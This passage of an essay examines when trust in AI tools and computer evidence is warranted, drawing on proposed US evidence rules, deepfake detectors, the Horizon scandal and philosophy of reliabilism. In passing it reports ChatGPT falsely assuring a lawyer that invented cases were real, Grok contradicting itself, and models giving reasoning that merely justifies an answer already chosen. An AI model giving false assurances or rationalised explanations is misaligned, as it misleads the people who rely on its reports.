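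Redundancy isn't a strong reason to reject Rule 707, because the rule would change little if judges would apply Rule 702 to such evidence anyway, and it is needed if some wouldn't. Its wording is a more serious problem. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, also objected to the rule's breadth, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes. Narrowing the rule to AI meets part of this objection, but the draft defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives, which could still include much ordinary software.

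The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) raises another objection, that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. This could happen if lawyers read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. A jury would then hear a result that nobody in the courtroom could explain or answer questions about. The revised draft reduces this danger by normally requiring an expert. The note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

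Rule 707 was still a draft in late 2026. In May the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment until technical experts had examined it, and in June its parent committee left it for further study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October on whether the courts need Rule 707 or a separate rule on deepfakes.

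### When a party says the video is fake

A party who wants to show a jury a video usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. The committee's minutes describe two recent rulings, without naming the cases, in which judges treated suspected deepfakes very differently. A New York appeal court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that this would force parties to prove in every case that their videos weren't deepfakes. A federal court in Virginia admitted a video despite a credible claim that it was fake, because a witness had vouched for it.

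Under the committee's draft rule 901(c), the challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, said the rule would change the outcome of both cases. It would also make some testimony insufficient. A witness can currently authenticate a video by recognising the people in it, but people would also recognise them in a good deepfake, so recognising them is little evidence that the video is real.

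A challenger might offer a detector's flag at the first step. A flag from BitMind's video detector multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 24, so it would make fabrication more likely than not only if more than 1 in 25 comparable exhibits were fake, or if other evidence raised the odds. If the challenger wanted the jury to hear about the flag, the detector's reliability would also be at issue.

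Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could get past the first step if deepfakes become undetectable. Capra answered that there may be other signs, such as the device a file came from or the genuine items stored around it. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, thought a defendant might meet the requirement with a sworn statement that he wasn't the person in the video. If so, the first step would exclude few people, but guilty defendants could still force prosecutors to hire experts.

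Nobody knows how often courts encounter deepfakes. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake, and the committee took this into account when it decided to wait. But the survey counted only challenges, so it would have missed any fake that nobody suspected. One judge reported that a defendant had fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment, and had later pleaded guilty to doing so. The committee prepared Rule 901(c) so that it could act quickly, but even if it had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule couldn't have taken effect before December 2028.

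### Can a trial cope with perfect fakes?

*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026, *George Washington Law Review*) argues that courts can cope even with fakes that no test can distinguish from genuine recordings. It criticises proposals that rely on experts to detect fakes, because these assume that every fake contains some flaw. Courts have long heard evidence that is easy to falsify, including oral testimony, paintings and photographs. According to the article, the main safeguard has been the adversarial process, in which each side challenges the other's evidence and jurors learn about the context it came from.

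Suppose a video appears to show a man stealing from a warehouse, and no expert can find anything wrong with it. The man can still call as a witness a colleague who was with him elsewhere, ask who first had the file, and point out that it surfaced only after he had quarrelled with the person who produced it. Fact-checkers used the same sort of evidence to confirm the Netanyahu café video. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to get better at weighing such evidence as they stop trusting recordings automatically, and think this could make people better at judging what is real.

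The comparison with older evidence shows that trials can continue when evidence is easy to fake, but it doesn't show how often juries reached the right verdict. A fabricated video may also be harder to overcome than a lie. Furman told the committee that jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something. And having each side test the other's evidence works well only if both can afford it.

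The Horizon trials were adversarial too, and they produced the same kind of error hundreds of times. Defendants could in principle question the evidence, but they had far fewer resources than the Post Office. Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position in the scandal. The transcript published by Westminster Brief includes a complaint that legal aid for defendants is "outrageously low" compared with what private prosecutors can recover in costs.

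Horizon doesn't fully refute Diamantis and colleagues' argument, because they are writing about fake recordings. A man falsely shown in a warehouse knows where he really was, and a friend or a bus ticket may support him at little cost. If experts can't find signs of fakery in the video, being unable to hire one doesn't hurt him. But he may need an investigator to get phone records or trace the file. A subpostmaster with a false shortfall was worse off, because the best evidence of the error was inside the other side's computer. Someone whom facial recognition has wrongly matched with a suspect may have both problems.

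Requiring an expert can also hurt poor people. Under the revised Rule 707, a prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert to present a facial-recognition match. That requirement would protect poor defendants, but they would ordinarily need an expert too if they wanted to use an AI tool to show that a recording was fake. Judges could reduce the cost by accepting published, independent tests more readily than the draft's phrase "exceptional circumstances" suggests. One good study of a detector could then be used in thousands of trials, though somebody would still have to show that the study applied to the recording in each case.

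### Who can notice an error and be heard

Courts need some default trust in machines. An ordinary trial may include call records, card payments and timestamps that neither side doubts, and proving that every computer had worked correctly would take time without catching many errors. Philosophers who defend default trust in testimony make a similar point, but they add that evidence of unreliability should override that trust. This protects people only if the evidence can reach those who are trusting.

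In the Post Office Horizon cases, the subpostmasters were best placed to notice the error, because those who hadn't taken any money knew that something was wrong. But they couldn't see the records that might have shown what it was, and courts gave their testimony less weight than the computer's output. Trusting a machine by default is defensible only where the people who would notice an error can see the evidence and have their objections taken seriously.

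Text messages usually meet this condition. If a prosecutor presents a message with the wrong date, the recipient may have a copy on their own phone to show the court. The Ministry of Justice has suggested that messages may need different treatment from evidence that software generates, and the recipient's ability to check them is a good reason for the distinction. A facial-recognition match fails the condition if the accused can't find out how the system works or how many other faces scored almost as high. Rule 707 would bring it closer to meeting the condition, because the rule would give the accused notice and its explanatory note raises the question of whether independent evaluators have access to the system.

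Companies may object that opening their systems would expose trade secrets. The note mentions research licences as one way to give outsiders access, and a court could also restrict who sees the details. A company may refuse any such arrangement, but it then has a weak claim to a court's trust.

Access must also come while the evidence still exists. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks that were sometimes corrupted. When Beamish first raised convictions based on it, the Post Office had no information about the program, and campaigners had to piece together the details from people who had used it. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group told the Post Office in June 2026 that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. The Post Office was opposing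 the first appeal. The woman in one of the cases had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

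## What separates the cases, and which account of warranted trust fits them

The tools in the eight cases measure different things, and people's chances of catching their mistakes differ just as much.

| Case | What the tool measures | Are its error rates known for these items? | Can users notice errors? | Independent check | Who answers for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detectors | Resemblance to AI-written text | Fairly well for admissions essays, less well for other writing | The writer can, the reader rarely | Drafts, editing history, talking to the writer | Mostly the teacher or editor who acts on the flag |
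| Deepfake detectors on new forgeries | Traces like those in known forgeries | No, because they depend on which program made the fake | Rarely, though an operator may see a shift | Tracing where the item came from | Often nobody |
| Netanyahu café video | Traces of AI in the footage | No | Only people who were there or knew the place | The café's pictures, older footage | Hive, which didn't answer questions |
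| SynthID | A mark that an AI tool added | Only from Google's tests on older photographs | The photographer can notice a false mark | The camera's original file | Google, which responded unevenly |
| Two tools that agree | Whatever each tool measures | For old web pages, seldom elsewhere | Only when the tools disagree | Dated archives, witnesses | Nobody, for the combination |
| Grok as fact-checker | Nothing fixed | Roughly, from small samples | By comparing answers or opening sources | Published fact-checks | X, which ignored questions |
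| Experiments on users | Whether a headline or face is genuine | The researchers know, most participants don't | Poorly | The researchers' answer key | The researchers |
| Computer evidence in court | In Horizon's case, money missing from a branch | No, and the Post Office held the records | The accused could, but courts believed the computer | Error logs that defendants couldn't get | The Post Office, years later |

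A wrong verdict usually looked just like a right one. Nothing about Hive's 96.9 percent, Grok's confirmation of a fake airport video or Horizon's false shortfalls showed that they were mistakes. People discovered such errors through other kinds of evidence, such as a café's photographs. The tools also measured something narrower than what people wanted to know. A detector measures wording when a university wants to know whether a student cheated, and Horizon calculated a balance when a court wanted to know whether a subpostmaster stole.

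The cases differ most in whether anyone listened to the people who could notice an error. Google updated its watermark reader after Full Fact published five politicians' complaints, while courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters who said the computer was wrong.

Whether a tool explains itself is also not a reliable sign of its accuracy. Grok gives reasons and sometimes links, but it agreed with fact-checkers little more than half the time. Pangram gives only a label, yet it wrongly called at most 1 in 1,000 old admissions essays AI-written. These are different tasks, so the figures don't rank the tools. Philosophers who write about trust in AI disagree about whether accuracy or explanation is what matters.

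### A tested process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing a computer simulation that has more steps than any person could check. According to their *computational reliabilism*, the belief is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup from the same machine will probably be good too, which you couldn't assume if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck.

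On this view nobody has to follow the steps, but somebody needs evidence from outside the program. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification, which checks that the program solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation, which checks the results against the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
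- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

Each source must be reliable too. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated isn't trustworthy if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

The account fits text detectors well. Nobody can say exactly why Pangram flags an essay, but its record on essays written before ChatGPT counts as validation in this sense. Robustness analysis explains when a second detector helps. The free version of Pangram and Binoculars work on different principles and rarely shared false alarms on old web pages. By contrast, nine language models that judged the same questions provided about as much evidence as two independent votes.

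In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and adds that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954, but did no better than chance when they retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, so it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that the result justifies calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about.

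The conclusion is right, but the argument fits poorly with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time. If the network identified criminals in the street 95 percent of the time, a reliabilist would have to take it seriously. A simpler explanation is that the test didn't show this, and that the network was reliable, at best, on its own collection of photographs. The 0.954 is an AUC, which measures how well the network ranks faces, not the share it classifies correctly. About 39 percent of the photographs showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes, far more than in most crowds, and the two sets of photographs may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with crime.

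The main difficulty for computational reliabilism is that a tool can be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose advice on cancer treatment matched only a fraction of local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark, despite its success in the United States. Buijsman observes in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs, so whether a user's belief counts as justified depends on the range chosen for measuring reliability. The woman with the clip of the minister's resignation faces the same reference-class problem.

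Comparisons between people and machines have the same problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that which is more reliable can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. Algorithms are better than people at spotting fake still faces, but on shaky home videos people beat the average detector by 24 percentage points. Telling users to defer to whichever is better at detecting fakes therefore gives them no single answer.

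Some philosophers therefore make weaker claims about what reliability justifies. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent version of the account, holds that a reliable process gives people *defeasible* reasons, which other evidence can override, to use its outputs in further deliberation. Duede (2022) goes further and denies that past performance alone can justify scientists' reliance on deep learning. That seems too strict for a detector that is regularly tested on new items, but it is a fair warning about one last tested before the latest generators came out.

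### Somebody to answer for it

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks that reliability leaves out an essential part of warranted trust, which is people who can take responsibility. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they couldn't check. She argues that this is acceptable because they trust people who can answer for the work, and because that trust is supported by training, peer review and records that let others retrace it. Instruments fit this account because somebody understands them, just as crossing a bridge means trusting its engineers and builders rather than the bridge itself.

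Many AI systems break the chain because nobody, not even their builders, fully understands how they reach their results. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture, and nobody is entirely sure why it works. She concludes that reliance on such systems is blind, and that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but ignore responsibility.

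Koskinen calls trust in a system blind when nobody can vouch for its inner workings, whereas blind trust usually means trusting a system regardless of its accuracy. A scientist who drops a classifier as soon as it fails a test is blind only in Koskinen's sense. Fixing that kind of blindness requires somebody who understands the system, while fixing the usual kind requires tests and people who act on them.

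Critics have questioned whether the first remedy is necessary. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may be unusually strict, and argues that developers can be held responsible for systems whose workings are opaque to them. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without this kind of trust. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape by other means, so outsiders can check the predictions' accuracy without having them explained.

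Koskinen argues that science doesn't accept an opaque hunch as a justification, in reply to the objection that human minds are opaque too and that we rely on doctors who can't say how they recognised a disease. Researchers may get an idea in any way, but they have to support it with reasons that others can examine. Likewise, she considers an opaque AI system harmless if it only suggests a hypothesis that people then establish separately. By this standard, a teacher may treat a flag as a reason to open an inquiry, for example by asking for drafts, but not as proof of guilt.

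The White House picture illustrates her worry. Gemini gave contradictory answers about its watermark, and only Google could have found out why, but it offered no explanation. Horizon is harder for her account to explain, because it had an owner and a contractor whom others could hold responsible, and engineers who could in principle trace a fault through its code. That didn't protect the subpostmasters, because the people responsible had reasons not to look for faults and nobody made them look. The case required an arrangement that obliged someone to take responsibility, more than it required an agent capable of taking it.

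Alvarado takes a middle position, allowing trust in AI only as a provider of information. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, he adds that it is a mistake to model this trust on our trust in a doctor who cares for us, or even in a medicine. His view correctly implies that people are wrong to let Grok's name, rather than its record, affect how readily they believe a fact-check. But he identifies the kind of trust without saying when a tool has earned it. His view also risks overlooking the company behind the tool. A watermark reader has no motives, but Google has an interest in what its reader reports, and that interest is relevant to how good a source of information the reader is.

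### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for a tool that has proved better than its user, and compares two ways of responding to such a tool. According to *preemptionism*, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, users should replace their own reasons with the tool's verdict. According to the *total evidence view*, which Lange prefers, they should add the verdict to their own reasons.

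The argument for replacement is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make the result less accurate. An example shows how far this is true. Ann is right 70 percent of the time, and a detector is right 90 percent of the time. If half the items are fake and Ann's errors are independent of the detector's, the detector's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and Ann's has a ratio of 7/3.

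| | Items in 100 | Odds that the detector is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann agrees | 66 | 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Ann disagrees | 34 | 9 ÷ 7/3 ≈ 3.9 to 1 | 79% |

Ann should accept the detector's verdict in both rows, so if she only needs a yes or no, she loses nothing by replacing her own reasons with it. But she would then be 90 percent sure of every verdict and wouldn't know which ones are more likely to be wrong. The 34 disagreements contain 7 of the detector's 10 errors, so if she has time to investigate a third of the items, she should choose those.

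Replacement does worse when the user has strong evidence that the detector never saw. With an illustrative base rate of 2 percent, Hive's score gave the café video a 39 percent chance of being fake. Suppose the café's own photographs are 20 times as likely to exist if the visit was real, which lowers that chance to about 3 percent. Someone who let the score replace everything else would still put the chance at 96.9 percent.

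Lange argues that users should defer to an authority by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the area where people have validated the tool, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that plausibly didn't factor into the tool's answer. These rules handle several of the cases sensibly. NewsGuard's five image detectors disagreed on 35 of 45 pictures, so anyone who considered the detectors comparably reliable would have held back on most of the pictures.

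The fourth rule is the weak one because it lets users add bad reasons as well as good ones. People who thought the café video was fake, for example, believed the experts had missed coffee that didn't spill and a pocket that seemed to jump. The experiments suggest that many users add bad reasons. People who saw the verdicts of a detector that was 90 percent accurate did much worse than if they had accepted every verdict. The total evidence view is correct about what to do with good evidence, but most people need help judging how good their own evidence is.

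Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify as authorities but that some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job, have passed clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

### Watching for signs of failure

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. Koskinen warns scientists not to take this attitude towards an instrument without good reasons. *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") accepts that people can trust AI in this way but argues they should never do so blindly, however well the system is designed. Trust should come with *vigilance*, a disposition to start asking questions again when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance differs from constantly looking for such signs, which would mean not trusting at all.

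A user is vigilant in this sense if they read Grok's other answers about the wrecked airport, notice that they contradict each other and stop believing any of them. But vigilance requires warning signs, and a person with a single clip and a single score has none. Biswas could spot unfamiliar forgeries from the scores of whole batches of frames, but only an operator sees those scores. People can also be vigilant about the wrong things, as the viewers who counted Netanyahu's fingers were.

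Two frameworks from 2026 would make the systems themselves provide better signs. Karnatak and colleagues set three conditions for generative AI, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. A system must communicate its limits (*humility*), let users inspect and contest its grounds (*access*), and avoid discounting what particular groups of people know.

ChatGPT lacked humility in the case of two American lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases it had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A system that admits ignorance indiscriminately isn't much help either. Karnatak and colleagues describe an assistant for development policy that declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users took the refusals as a sign that the assistant was weak. With more than 4,000 reports,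 it declined fewer than 10 percent, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. Users can learn something from a refusal only if the system refuses more often when it would have been wrong.

Access to evidence is valuable when people use it. In one evaluation, legal research tools that cite sources gave fabricated or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Some of the unsupported answers cited real cases, so a lawyer could find those errors only by reading the cases. Text detectors are a problem for the access condition because a teacher can't inspect the grounds for a flag, but good tests can make the flag worth taking seriously. Karnatak and colleagues allow for this by accepting audits or summaries of evidence where a company can't disclose how its system works.

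The third condition is a matter of knowledge as well as fairness. In the Horizon cases, courts discounted the people best placed to report the fault. Reliability can also depend on who is asking. In an experiment that Karnatak and colleagues cite, five AI models gave more complete medical guidance when the same case came from a physician than when it came from a patient. An error rate measured on questions from experts may therefore not hold for everyone else.

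*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), requires AI systems to be competent, to behave honestly and humbly, and to be *falsifiable*. A falsifiable system presents its claims so that others could prove them wrong, with a record of its evidence and a statement of what would change its conclusion. The paper concedes that the reasoning today's models display is often a plausible justification for an answer already chosen. Falsifiability also helps only if someone checks. ChatGPT's false claim about the Glasgow fire was precise and easy to refute, but it could still mislead anyone who didn't check it.

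Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two AI agents disagree, a third could examine their records and decide. That would add little if the third tended to make the same mistakes as one of the others. Their observation that trustworthiness comes partly from institutions is more useful. Human experts are credible partly because they face peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and an AI tool needs something similar.

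### A definition

Each account supplies part of the answer. Trust in a tool's verdict is warranted if the user relies on it because of good reasons to think that all of the following are true:

1. The question is one that the tool measures.
2. Someone has established how accurate the tool is on items like this one, by means that don't depend on the tool or on others that share its mistakes.
3. The conclusion takes the base rate and other evidence into account, as well as the verdict.
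4. Someone who could detect a failure is watching for it, and others will act on what that person reports.

The second condition is computational reliabilism limited to a specified range, and the third comes from the total evidence view. The fourth keeps Koskinen's demand for responsibility without requiring anyone to understand every step of the program. It also guards against relying on old tests after companies have updated their tools or forgers have learned to evade them.

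Trust in a tool can be warranted even if the tool isn't very accurate. A person who knows that it is right 70 percent of the time can have warranted trust in it, as long as they believe its verdicts with no more confidence than that. A tool's two possible answers may also warrant different amounts of trust. On videos like those in its test, for example, a flag from the deepfake detector WaveRep could warrant a good deal of trust, and the absence of a flag hardly any.

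A high-confidence flag on an admissions essay comes close to meeting all four conditions if the university uses it to open an inquiry and listens to the applicant. It fails the first if the university treats it as proof of cheating. A SynthID mark is good evidence that AI made or edited a picture, though it meets the second condition less well than it should until outsiders have tested the SynthID reader on recent photographs. The absence of a mark fails the first condition when used to judge whether a picture is real. Hive's score for the café video failed the second condition, and people who took the score at face value ignored the third. Grok's answer about a video posted ten minutes ago also fails the second. Horizon failed the second and the fourth.

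Blind trust, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the tool is accurate. It would continue even if the tool started to fail, because nothing would reach the user and change what they do. If a failed test, a correction or a colleague's complaint would make them stop, their trust isn't blind, though it may still lack good reasons. Selective trust can also be blind. Someone who posts a detector's score when it suits their side and dismisses it otherwise appears to be exercising judgement, but their reliance depends on their opinions rather than the tool's accuracy. Distrust can be blind too, if it would continue however accurate the tool was.

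### What a layperson can leave to others

Hardly anyone who asks whether a clip is real knows the base rate of fakes or has read a validation study, so the definition may seem too strict.

But Hardwig's layperson needed only good reason to think that someone else had the evidence, and the same is true here. Koskinen cites the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's remark that we depend on a wide network of people who "police" our epistemic communities. Suppose the woman with the clip consults a broadcaster's verification team instead of a free website. The team has tested its detector on recent political footage, knows roughly how often such clips turn out to be fake, looks for other recordings and publishes its mistakes. She doesn't need the figures herself, only some reason to think that the team works like this, and its published corrections are a good one. A service that has never admitted an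 error is usually more likely to have left its errors unreported than to have made none.

She still has to do some of the work herself. Only she knows if her question is whether AI made the clip or whether the minister has resigned. She may also be the only one who knows that the clip came from a cousin who forwards hoaxes.

This reply doesn't make trust warranted for most people who use detectors today. A community can hold the evidence for them only if it has gathered some, and for many tools nobody outside the company has tested the current version. Communities can also be wrong. Someone who read in 2005 that a court had convicted a subpostmaster of theft had fairly good reason to believe it, since courts exist to check such evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, that reader's trust was justified but not well-grounded. Like any definition that relies on the evidence available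 to people, this one can't guarantee that those with warranted trust are never deceived.

### The man who picked the right detector

A reliabilist may object that the four conditions are just a complicated way of saying that the tool should be accurate. If a detector is right 99 percent of the time, its users will be right 99 percent of the time, whatever their reasons for using it.

Suppose one of ten detectors on the web is right 99 percent of the time and the other nine are no better than a coin toss. A man chooses the one with the nicest logo, and it happens to be the accurate one. His beliefs are now as accurate as those of a user who chose it after reading independent tests, but he would have believed any of the other nine just as firmly.

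The reliabilist can answer that the relevant process includes the way he chose. Choosing by logo, if logos have nothing to do with accuracy, leads to a correct verdict only

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 55%

of the time, so his belief isn't the product of a reliable process after all. This is a good answer, but it gives up the claim that the tool's accuracy is enough. What has to be reliable is the whole practice of choosing a tool, interpreting its verdicts and noticing when it goes wrong, and the four conditions describe such a practice.

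The case also works with only one detector. Suppose it is excellent, and the man uses it because it is the only one he has heard of. Then the company releases an update that makes it wrongly flag 30 percent of genuine videos. The careful user hears about the complaints and stops using it. The man keeps using it because its accuracy was never among his reasons for doing so. A reliable detector, like Goldman's espresso machine, will probably give another good result tomorrow, but only the careful user would notice if it stopped being reliable.
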